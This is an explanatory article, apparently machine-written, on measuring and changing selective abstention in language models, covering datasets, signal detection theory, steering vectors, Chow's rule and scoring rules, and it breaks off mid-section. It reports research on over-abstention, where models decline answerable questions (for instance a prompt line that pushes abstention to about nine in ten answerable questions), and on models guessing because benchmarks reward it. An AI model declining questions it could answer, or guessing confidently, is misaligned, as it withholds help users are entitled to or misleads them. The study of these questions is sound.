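# Why simple interventions on abstention affect answerable and unanswerable questions alike

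## What selective abstention is and how it is measured

Abstention means declining to answer a question, for instance by saying "I don't know" or by choosing an option such as "unanswerable". The term is used mostly in research on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often produce a fluent answer whether or not the question has one. Abstention is selective when a model declines the questions it cannot answer and still answers the rest. A model can decline more often without becoming more selective, and telling these two changes apart requires careful measurement.

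*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) illustrates the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions with a paragraph on American conservation law. The paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A reader can find in it which whales the treaty protected, but can't answer "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" because the paragraph never names the treaty. A model that answers too readily gets the whale question right but gives "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the treaty's name, which is wrong but looks like the kind of answer the question calls for.

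Two teams try to fix this model. The first produces a cautious version that declines both questions, and the second produces a selective version that declines the question about the treaty's name but still answers the one about whales. The two versions will get the same score on a test that asks only about the treaty's name.

### Why a question may have no answer

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and sorts the reasons for it by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge, or human values.

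The query group covers several defects. The context may lack the answer, as when someone asks how many stamps the USSR produced in 1938 and supplies an encyclopedia page without the figure. A premise may be false. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) quotes a Reddit user who asked how power plants store current, which they do not do. The wording may be ambiguous or incomplete, as in "What causes the symptoms?" when no illness is named. The question may also have no settled answer, such as what the fastest form of transportation will be in 2050, an example from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Real collections of questions mix these defects. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports a hand analysis of 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, with false premises and ill-defined queries among the categories.

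A gap in the model's own knowledge is different because it depends on the model as well as the question. Wen and colleagues give the example of the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, whose name rarely appears in training text. The question has an answer, which some models may know and should give, while others should abstain. A dataset therefore cannot give the question a single label that is correct for every model.

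Refusals based on human values are a separate category. A model that declines to explain how to exploit someone is responding to the potential harm, and may well be able to answer. Wen and colleagues also include in this category questions that treat the model as a person, such as a request to keep a secret. A model can be strict about harmful requests but careless about unanswerable questions, or the reverse, which is a reason to exclude safety refusals from any count meant to track answerability.

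### Which replies count as abstentions

Research groups use different criteria to decide which replies count as abstentions. Yin and colleagues compared each reply with a set of sentences expressing uncertainty and counted it as uncertain if any part of it had a similarity above 0.75. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a second language model to classify replies as abstentions or attempts to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a language model as judge, with instructions to count any reply that points out a problem with the question as an abstention.

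The choice of rule matters most for questions with false premises. Yu and colleagues argue that the best response to such a question is to correct the premise, and that the question is in this sense answerable. The *Over-Searching* rule counts the same correction as an abstention. Hedged replies are also hard to classify. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for a reply that disclaims knowledge and then guesses anyway. Abstention rates from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare, although comparisons between models or settings within one study are more reliable.

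### Datasets that recur

Five datasets supply much of the evidence on the subject.

- SQuAD 2.0, by Rajpurkar and colleagues, adds 53,775 questions without answers to an older set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs; crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable and made sure each paragraph held a tempting wrong answer.
- SelfAware, by Yin and colleagues, has 1,032 unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and 2,337 answerable ones, with no accompanying passage.
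- CREPE, by Yu and colleagues, has about 8,400 questions that people really asked on Reddit, roughly a quarter of which rest on a false premise.
- MuSiQue, which *MuSiQue* (2021) introduces, has questions that require two to four linked facts, and gives each answerable question an unanswerable twin whose passages lack one of those facts.
- UNK-VQA, by Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, has about 10,000 questions about images, made by altering the question or the picture in one of five ways; at least three people judged whether each could still be answered.

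High scores are easier to get on some of these sets than on others. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained a classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only the words of each question and no language model. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, was 0.87 on SelfAware but only 0.59 on CREPE (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical or speculative and its answerable ones are trivia, so vocabulary alone is often enough to tell them apart. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly argues that recognizing a SelfAware question as subjective takes reading comprehension but doesn't require a model to know its own limits.

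The labels also contain errors. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 SQuAD 2.0 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had answers. If that rate held across the dataset, a flawless reader would abstain on only about 93 percent of the questions with that label.

### Two rates, and why one is not enough

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. In the opening example, the cautious version scores 1 on both, while the selective version scores 1 on recall and 0 on over-abstention.

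Published definitions vary. In Wen and colleagues' survey, the denominator of recall also includes answerable questions that the model got wrong, on the reasoning that it should have declined those too. If a model declines 50 of 100 unanswerable questions and gives wrong answers to 30 answerable ones, its recall is 0.50 by the plain definition and 50/130, or 0.38, by the survey's. The survey's over-conservativeness score is the same as the over-abstention rate.

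A model that declines every question gets perfect recall, because it never misses an unanswerable one. Other single scores give it partial credit. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a system that always abstains gets 48.9 points out of 100 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, which is the percentage of questions in the set that have no answer. The best system they tried got 66.3. Yin and colleagues score SelfAware with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Declining every question there yields an F1 of about 0.47, calculated from the dataset's counts. MuSiQue is stricter. It pairs answerable and unanswerable questions, and a model that misjudges either one gets nothing for the pair, so always abstaining earns zero.

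Recent papers still sometimes present recall on its own. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model to refuse and then explain what is missing, claims the strongest refusal performance on SelfAware among the systems it compares. That result means little without knowing how the model treats answerable questions, which the paper addresses separately. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes in its review of the field that large evaluations, including AbstentionBench, find that abstention remains poor across many kinds of unanswerable questions.

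Scoring by correct answers alone has the opposite fault. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Accuracy on answerable questions cannot replace a missing over-abstention rate, because a model can attempt a question and get it wrong. Wagner tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, and their accuracy on its answerable questions ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. A model with accuracy that low could still have an over-abstention rate of zero if it attempted every question and got most of them wrong.

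The two measures can also move separately. A model might answer 90 of 100 answerable questions, 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and then decline 23 more after some change. Its accuracy stays at 60 percent if all 23 had been wrong answers and drops to 37 percent if all had been right, but its over-abstention rate is 33 percent either way. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction* examined one such case, with questions about radiology reports.

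*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) compares pooled answers from 13 models before and after adding a worked example of an unanswerable question to the prompt. With the example, the models declined 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. These new abstentions removed mostly good answers. The earlier answers had an average F1 (here, overlap with the reference answer) of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the questions the models continued to answer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

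Some methods would score better on accuracy than on over-abstention. Wagner found that a model's confidence in its answer, measured by the probability it assigns to its own words, separated correct answers from wrong ones but barely separated wrong answers from replies to unanswerable questions. A system that abstains whenever confidence is low will therefore abstain on many answerable questions that it would have got wrong. These abstentions raise the over-abstention rate without reducing the number of correct answers.

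### Discrimination and criterion

Even with both rates, it can be hard to tell whether a model has become better at choosing which questions to abstain on, for example when recall rises from 50 to 80 percent and over-abstention rises from 10 to 33 percent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, converts the two rates into two other quantities. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the theory to language models, but with correct and incorrect answers in place of answerable and unanswerable questions.

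The theory treats each question as yielding some amount of evidence that it is unanswerable. Across many questions the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for answerable questions and a higher one for unanswerable questions, and the model abstains whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them; a lower value means more abstention everywhere. When the curves have equal widths, both follow from the two rates:

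d′ = z(recall) − z(over-abstention)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(over-abstention)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. These invented results are for the three models from the opening example, on a test with 100 questions of each kind.

| Model | Recall | Over-abstention | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
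| Original | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Cautious version | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| Selective version | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

For the original model, d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and c is −½ (0 − 1.28) = 0.64. The cautious version has the same d′ and a much lower c, as a fixed shift of the threshold would produce. Only the selective version discriminates better. Subtracting over-abstention from recall would have hidden this, because the difference grows from 0.40 to 0.47 in the cautious version even though discrimination does not improve.

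AUROC also measures discrimination, and it can be computed from d′ if the score distributions are bell curves of equal width. A d′ of 1.28 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82, and 2.12 to about 0.93. But AUROC requires a graded score for every question and does not depend on the chosen threshold, so two models with the same AUROC can abstain at very different rates, as Cacioli stresses. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in terms of coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Adjusting the threshold on a score produces a curve of coverage and risk, while a model trained to abstain gives only one point, so the paper compares the two at equal coverage.

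The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly. With one common correction, a model that declines all 200 questions in the example gets a d′ of 0 and a c of about −2.58. The formula also assumes that the two curves have equal widths, which is a more serious concern. In all of Cacioli's conditions the widths were unequal, with a slope between 0.52 and 0.84, where equal widths would give 1. Those figures concern correctness and may not apply to answerability. If a slope of 0.6 did apply, though, moving the original model's threshold until over-abstention reached 33 percent would bring recall to only 69 percent, and the formula would show d′ falling to 0.94 even though the underlying evidence had not changed. Small differences in d′ between models with very different abstention rates are therefore somewhat suspect.

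### Activations, directions, steering and probes

Several methods for changing abstention work inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for one token at one layer.

A direction is a fixed vector, in the same space as the activations, that researchers associate with some property. Lavi and colleagues obtain candidate directions for unanswerability by subtracting the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, at a given layer and at a token just before the reply begins.

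Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. If h is the original activation and v is the direction, the later layers receive h + v and compute the reply from that. In its simplest form, steering adds the same vector for every question.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, often by logistic regression, to read a property from activations. A direction can serve the same purpose. Lavi and colleagues project each question's activation onto a direction and classify the question as unanswerable if the resulting number exceeds a threshold. Reading an activation doesn't change the model's reply, and the result varies with the question.

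## Theory: what a uniform change can and cannot do

A uniform intervention makes the same change for every question, such as adding a fixed instruction to the prompt or a steering vector at constant strength. An input-conditional intervention uses a signal from the question to decide whether the change applies or how strong it is. Algebra shows that, in the simplest cases, a uniform change can make a model abstain more or less often but can't improve how it ranks unanswerable questions against answerable ones. Real models differ from these cases in several ways, some of which do affect this ranking.

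### Adding a constant to one score

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a model can abstain by producing a single token that means "unanswerable", with logit z and probability p. The odds of abstaining, p/(1 − p), are then e^z divided by the sum of e raised to the logit of every other token.

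An engineer now adds a constant b to z for every question. The top of the fraction becomes e^(z+b), which is e^b times e^z, and the bottom stays the same. Therefore:

new odds = e^b × old odds

With b = 2, the multiplier is about 7.39. A question with a 0.02 probability of abstention has odds of 0.0204, which rise to 0.151, a probability of about 0.13. A question with a probability of 0.40 has odds of 0.667, which rise to 4.93, a probability of about 0.83. The second question still ranks above the first, because multiplying all the odds by the same positive number keeps the questions in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it does not change.

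If the model abstains whenever abstention is more likely than not, adding the bias produces the same decisions as leaving the logits alone and lowering the cut-off. The model now abstains when the original probability of abstention was above 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, instead of 0.50.

If a model samples its replies at random, in proportion to their probabilities, a logit bias can change d′ without improving the ranking. Suppose every answerable question has a 0.02 probability of abstention and every unanswerable one has 0.40. The bias raises the over-abstention rate from 0.02 to 0.13 and recall from 0.40 to 0.83, so d′ rises from 1.80 to 2.08. The d′ formula assumes bell curves, whereas a logit bias shifts the log-odds, and the gap between the two groups in log-odds is 3.49 both before and after. Like unequal curve widths, this mismatch is a reason to distrust small differences in d′.

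### A worked example with two bell curves

Signal detection theory shows how a uniform shift affects the two error rates. Suppose the evidence that a question is unanswerable follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for answerable questions and on 1.5 for unanswerable ones. Then d′ is 1.5 and AUROC is about 0.86. Adding 1 to the evidence for every question has the same effect as lowering the model's threshold for abstaining by 1.

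Balanced accuracy, in the last column of the table, is the average of recall and the share of answerable questions that the model attempts.

| Threshold | Recall | Over-abstention | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 | 77% |
| −0.5 | 98% | 69% | 1.5 | −1.25 | 64% |

At a threshold of 1.5, the model answers too often, including on half of the unanswerable questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises balanced accuracy by five points. Lowering it again to −0.5 reduces balanced accuracy by thirteen points, because at 0.5 the model was already answering few unanswerable questions but still answering many answerable ones.

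With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the ratio of the curves' heights at the threshold determines how many correct abstentions the model gains for each answer it loses when the threshold is lowered slightly. At 1.5, the curve for unanswerable questions is about three times as high as the other, so the model gains about three correct abstentions for every answer it loses. The curves cross at 0.75, where it gains one for each answer lost. At −0.5, it loses more than six answers for each extra correct abstention. Balanced accuracy therefore peaks at a threshold of 0.75, at just over 77 percent, and no uniform shift can raise it further for this model. Reaching 84 percent would require a d′ of 2.

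The best threshold also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they make up a tenth of the questions, the model chooses correctly between answering and abstaining 89 percent of the time with a threshold of 1.5, but only 71 percent of the time with a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, which looked like an improvement on a balanced test, would therefore make the model worse for users who mostly ask answerable questions.

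Two models can have similar scores but opposite problems. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied the related decision of whether a model should act, for instance by calling an external tool. On the When2Call benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. A push toward acting should therefore help gemma and hurt Phi. When Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion in other models, accuracy generally rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and fell where it had been too ready to act.

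A gain in balanced accuracy after a uniform change may therefore mean only that the original threshold was in a poor place.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Steering fits the same algebra if the rest of the model responds linearly. Let h be the activation for a question and v the steering direction. The projection of h on v, which Lavi and colleagues used to classify questions, is the dot product h·v, taking v to have length 1. After researchers add α times v, the projection becomes

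(h + αv)·v = h·v + α

With α = 3, a projection of 0.2 becomes 3.2, and one of 1.1 becomes 4.1. Every question's projection rises by the same amount, so a classifier that uses this projection ranks the questions as before. A linear probe along any other direction at that layer also keeps its ranking, because the vector shifts its score equally for every question.

The model's behaviour depends on how later layers use the activation h. Suppose the log-odds of abstaining are a linear function of h, w·h + k, where w is a list of weights and k is a constant. Steering then adds α(w·v) to the log-odds for every question, which is the constant b from the logit example. If w and v are at right angles, w·v is zero and the model's behaviour doesn't change, even though a probe along v shows a large shift.

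*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified language model. Steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)), and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. M(z) is a log-odds value that depends on the token but not on the context, so a steering vector in this model amounts to a fixed logit bias for each token.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to reach a compatible view in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as having a degree of belief that the current text calls for some behaviour, such as speaking as a particular persona. The log-odds of that belief are the sum of the log-odds before any evidence (the prior) and the weight of evidence in the prompt. On their account, steering changes the prior by an amount that does not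 depend on the input, while examples in the prompt add evidence.

To test the account, they asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions designed to reveal five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and gave the model up to 128 examples. Their formula predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence for an additive shift in those tasks, but the experiments did not involve abstention.

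The distinction between prior and evidence does not necessarily give examples in the prompt an advantage over steering, because the evidence Bigelow and colleagues describe is about which behaviour the prompt calls for, not whether a particular question has an answer. A fixed set of examples that conveys only "decline more often" could add the same amount to the log-odds for every question that follows, which would shift the criterion just as a steering vector does. Examples that convey a rule, such as declining when the passage lacks the answer, could affect different questions differently.

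### When a uniform change does alter discrimination

The algebra above assumes that an intervention shifts the log-odds of abstaining equally for every question. Unequal shifts also preserve the ranking of questions, and therefore AUROC, if the size of the shift depends only on a question's starting score and a higher starting score always leads to a higher final one. AUROC changes when questions with similar starting scores shift by different amounts.

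The result on steering strength shows how this can happen even in a simplified model. Suppose α is 1 and M is 2 for the abstain token. One question starts with abstention odds of 0.5, and its only rival reply is a token with M = 0. Steering multiplies its odds by e², giving 3.7. Another question starts with odds of 0.3, but its only rival reply has M = −1, so steering multiplies its odds by e³, giving 6.0. The second question now has the higher odds of abstaining because the vector affected the two rival replies differently.

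Changes of this kind can help or harm. In the bell-curve example, suppose a fixed vector raises the evidence by 1 for unanswerable questions but only by 0.5 for answerable ones. Then d′ rises from 1.5 to 2.0, and with the threshold still at 1.5, recall is 84 percent and over-abstention 16 percent. If the two shifts are swapped, d′ falls to 1.0 and the rates become 69 and 31 percent. Random differences in sensitivity also do harm: if each question's shift includes a random part with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to answerability, both curves widen and AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.77. A uniform change to the evidence therefore helps only if it happens to shift unanswerable questions more. A gate is meant to create this difference deliberately, by using a signal from the question to set the size of the shift.

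One likely cause of unequal responses is normalization. Most current language models rescale activations to a standard size between layers, so the effect of a steering vector depends on its length relative to the activation. A steering vector of length 5, added at right angles, turns an activation of length 10 by about 27 degrees but one of length 40 by only about 7 degrees. If the vector is extremely long, all the rescaled activations point in nearly the same direction, which leaves later layers with only very small differences between questions to use.

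Saturation is a separate problem that can mislead even when the underlying ranking is intact. If a model already abstains on every unanswerable question, pushing it further toward abstention can only add wrong abstentions. Dong and colleagues saw a similar effect in a tool-use benchmark. Mistral-24B already acted in nearly every case that called for action, and pushing it further toward acting lowered its accuracy by about ten points.

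Saturation also makes d′ hard to estimate. If the threshold in the bell-curve example drops to −2.5, then in a test with 100 questions of each kind, the model will typically abstain on all 100 unanswerable questions and 99 of the answerable ones. The usual correction for rates of 1 then gives a d′ of about 0.4, although the curves are still 1.5 apart.

Prompts are the hardest case to fit into the theory. Even if an instruction is the same for every question, the model processes it together with the question, so its effect on the log-odds need not be constant. An instruction to say "unanswerable" when unsure could work much like a logit bias. An instruction to find the sentence in the passage that contains the answer could make the model carry out a search it would otherwise have skipped. The results of that search would differ from one question to the next and could move the two bell curves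 further apart. The theory can't predict which of these effects a given prompt will have.

An activation change can also alter a computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces an intermediate value in a model with a false one. The model then applies the next step of the calculation to the false value. The paper treats this as a clear case of changing what the model computes from, and separately examines what one can conclude when an added vector only changes an answer. For abstention, the question is whether a vector improves the model's check for an answer or only makes "unanswerable" a more likely reply.

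Cacioli tested three models at seven temperatures and found that temperature, though a uniform setting, changed both discrimination and the criterion. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the AUROC for separating correct answers from incorrect ones rose by 0.07 to 0.15. Temperature divides all the logits by the same number before softmax. If there were only two possible replies, a temperature of 2 would halve the log-odds for every question and leave the questions in the same order. But higher temperatures also change which answers a model generates, so the scores at different temperatures describe different sets of answers. The higher AUROC did not reflect better knowledge, since the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 on trivia questions fell from 59 to 34 percent. Cacioli attributes the increase in AUROC to a wider spread in the probabilities the models gave their answers.

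### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) analysed when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to give an answer, and returned to the question in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects an input if p, the probability that its best answer is correct, is below a fixed threshold.

The threshold depends on the loss assigned to each outcome. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of r, between 0 and 1. If p is the machine's chance of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better when p is less than 1 − r. If r is 0.2, the machine should reject every input for which p is below 0.8.

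Chow's rule also gives the fewest expected errors for any given number of rejections. Suppose a policy accepts an input whose answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and rejects one whose answer has a 0.9 chance. Swapping the two keeps the number of rejections the same but reduces the expected errors on the accepted input from 0.4 to 0.1. Repeating such swaps until no more are possible produces a single threshold on p.

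This result depends on having the true probabilities. If the estimates contain errors, two inputs with the same estimated p can have very different chances of being answered correctly, and using different thresholds for different kinds of input can do better than using a single threshold.

For a question that has no answer, p is close to zero for any definite answer, so a model with accurate estimates would decline it under almost any penalties for errors and abstentions. The model would also decline answerable questions that it would probably get wrong, so even an ideal policy for avoiding errors may have an over-abstention rate above zero.

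### Scoring rules and guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare language models. Most of these tests count only correct answers and so reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks it examines, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who select models by such scores end up with models that guess.

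Their proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p, the chance of being right, exceeds t, so the best policy is to answer when p is higher than t and abstain when it is lower. The table below gives the expected score from answering for two values of p.

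| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, p = 0.6 | Expected score, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

With t = 0, the rule reduces to ordinary accuracy and every guess is worthwhile. With t = 0.75, the model should answer if its chance of being correct is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6, and with t = 0.9 it should abstain in both cases. These thresholds are the same as Chow's, with t = 1 − r.

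The version that appeared in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes the same incentive as a reward. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, so answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p exceeds t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses another scale, on which the expected score for answering is p minus the threshold. It uses this scale to evaluate models and, in some of its experiments, to train them.

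Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, short factual questions along with the scoring rule. The models abstained more as t increased. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. Under this rule, a negative total means that the share of correct answers among the attempted questions was below t. This could result from the models having poor estimates of their own chances or from failing to act on good ones.

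### Estimating the chance of being right

The scoring rule fixes the threshold, but a model also needs a separate estimate of p for each question. Out of 100 questions, a model might have a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 50 and a 0.1 chance on each of the rest. An informed and an uninformed version of this model can both follow the scoring rule perfectly, but the informed version can tell the two groups apart, while the uninformed version estimates its chance at 0.5 on every question.

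| t | Informed version answers | Expected total score | Uninformed version answers | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 41.7 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 30.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Raising t takes the uninformed version from answering every question to answering none, and no value of t makes it pick out the questions it is likely to get right. Its estimates are well calibrated even though it isn't selective at all, because it gives each question a 50 percent chance of being answered correctly and is right half the time.

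Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point formally in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They define a selective classifier as a classifier with a confidence score that abstains when the score is below a threshold. They compare it with an ideal classifier that accepts every correct prediction before any incorrect one. If the underlying classifier is right 60 percent of the time, the ideal one can answer 60 percent of inputs without an error, and at 80 percent coverage its accuracy is 60/80, or 75 percent. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the real system.

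Rabanser and Papernot split the gap into several sources, including noise in the data, limits of the classifier, and ranking error. Ranking error is the accuracy a system loses by accepting the wrong inputs. In the 100-question example, accepting the best 50 gives an expected accuracy of 0.9, while accepting 50 at random gives 0.5, so random acceptance has a ranking error of 0.4 at that coverage.

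They show that recalibration by a monotone function, one that never reverses the order of two scores, does little to close the gap. A function that turns every 0.9 into 0.7 and every 0.6 into 0.4 may make the scores better calibrated, but it doesn't change their order. Recalibration can still be useful when someone sets a threshold of 0.75 and wants that number to mean a 75 percent chance. Reducing the ranking error requires reordering the inputs, which requires more information about each one.

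Kalai and colleagues tested a simple source of such information. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For GPT-5, under the standard prompt with no scoring rule, this reduced accuracy over all questions from 0.49 to 0.42. But with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the average score for the same replies rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

A stated t can set the threshold only if the model uses it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted Gemma 27B's abstentions as a function of its confidence. Without an instructed threshold, the boundary between abstaining and answering was at 38.6 percent confidence. When the prompt specified a threshold, Gemma's decisions depended on both the threshold and its confidence, but it gave its confidence too little weight, so a rise of one percentage point in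 confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates three requirements for complying with a confidence threshold t, which a single abstention rate does not distinguish: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. Researchers can detect some failures to comply without knowing the model's estimates. If those estimates stay the same, a compliant model that declines a question at t = 0.5 will also decline it at t = 0.9. In twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate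 by less than one point, whereas compliant models would have abstained at least as often.

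## Experiments with prompts and output settings

A few words in a prompt can change how often a model abstains by tens of percentage points. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, models in Moon's experiment declined about nine in ten questions, even though all the questions had answers. When told never to abstain, the same models got between 35 and 61 percent of such questions right, so the line must have suppressed many correct answers.

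Moon also tested whether the models could apply a threshold without having to estimate anything. The prompt showed a candidate answer, gave the probability that it was correct, stated the scoring rule, and asked the model to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

Abstentions can remain somewhat selective even when a prompt greatly changes their rate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained on 72 percent of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with a cautionary prompt and on 35 percent with a neutral one. With both prompts, in all eight conditions tested, models abstained more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right. The abstentions were therefore not random, but this result alone doesn't show which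 prompt made them more selective.

Other prompts made models less selective or simply more cautious. Cacioli gave two models a conservative system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's question). The models refused 8 to 11 percent of questions, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) compared four prompts on questions about time-dependent facts, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompt with negative examples increased both correct and mistaken abstentions.

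### System prompts and safety refusals

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured d′ and c for a large set of system prompts. They studied refusals of harmful requests, so unsafe requests correspond to unanswerable questions and safe requests to answerable ones.

The experiment used 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, meaning how precise the prompt's rule is, with three wordings at each level. In the refusal family, a vague prompt reads "Be safety-first when responding", an explicit one names the kinds of request to refuse, and one at the third level also includes a fallback for uncertain cases.

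Ten open-weight models answered the same 850 requests, of which 600 were unsafe. Three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost. Averaged over all 13 models, clearer prompts lowered the criterion, while d′ changed too little to distinguish from chance:

| Clarity of the system prompt | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
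| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit with fallback | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The criterion does shift, but not by much. Converted back into rates, the averages in the first row correspond to refusing about 75 percent of unsafe requests and 5 percent of safe ones, and those in the last row correspond to refusing 80 and 6 percent.

Prompt family made a bigger difference. Prompts that prioritized refusing had an average c of 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts that prioritized answering, and the difference was in the same direction for every model. Family also had a small effect on d′, which was 2.46 for the answering prompts and 2.25 for the evidence prompts. After accounting for model and clarity, family explained 29 percent of the remaining variation in c and 8 percent of that in d′. The contrast was similar among the ten models given all 850 requests, with 36 percent for c and 6 percent for d′.

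The fallback prompts add new content as well as precision, which complicates the clarity result. The vague answering prompt doesn't mention refusal, while a fallback version tells the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. Some of the drop in c may therefore come from the mention of refusal rather than the added precision.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's measured d′ also depends on how they counted refusals. They treated a clarifying question as a non-refusal, and prompts in the clarification family raised the share of such replies from 32 to 47 percent. A model that recognizes a dangerous request but asks about the user's intent therefore gets a lower measured d′. Some scoring rules in research on unanswerable questions would count the same kind of reply as an abstention.

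The study gives some reason to expect that prompts will also shift the criterion for abstention, but the effects may differ in size. A model can often recognize a harmful request from its wording, but to tell whether a passage or picture contains an answer, it has to compare the question with the context. A prompt might make it do that more carefully. Testing this requires questions that the context does not answer.

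### Adding an unanswerable example

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* tests a prompt with an added example. Physicians wrote the study's 614 questions without seeing the reports, and a quarter of them had no answer there. The example pairs a question about gallbladder stones with a report on a patient whose gallbladder had already been removed and who had a stone in the bile duct.

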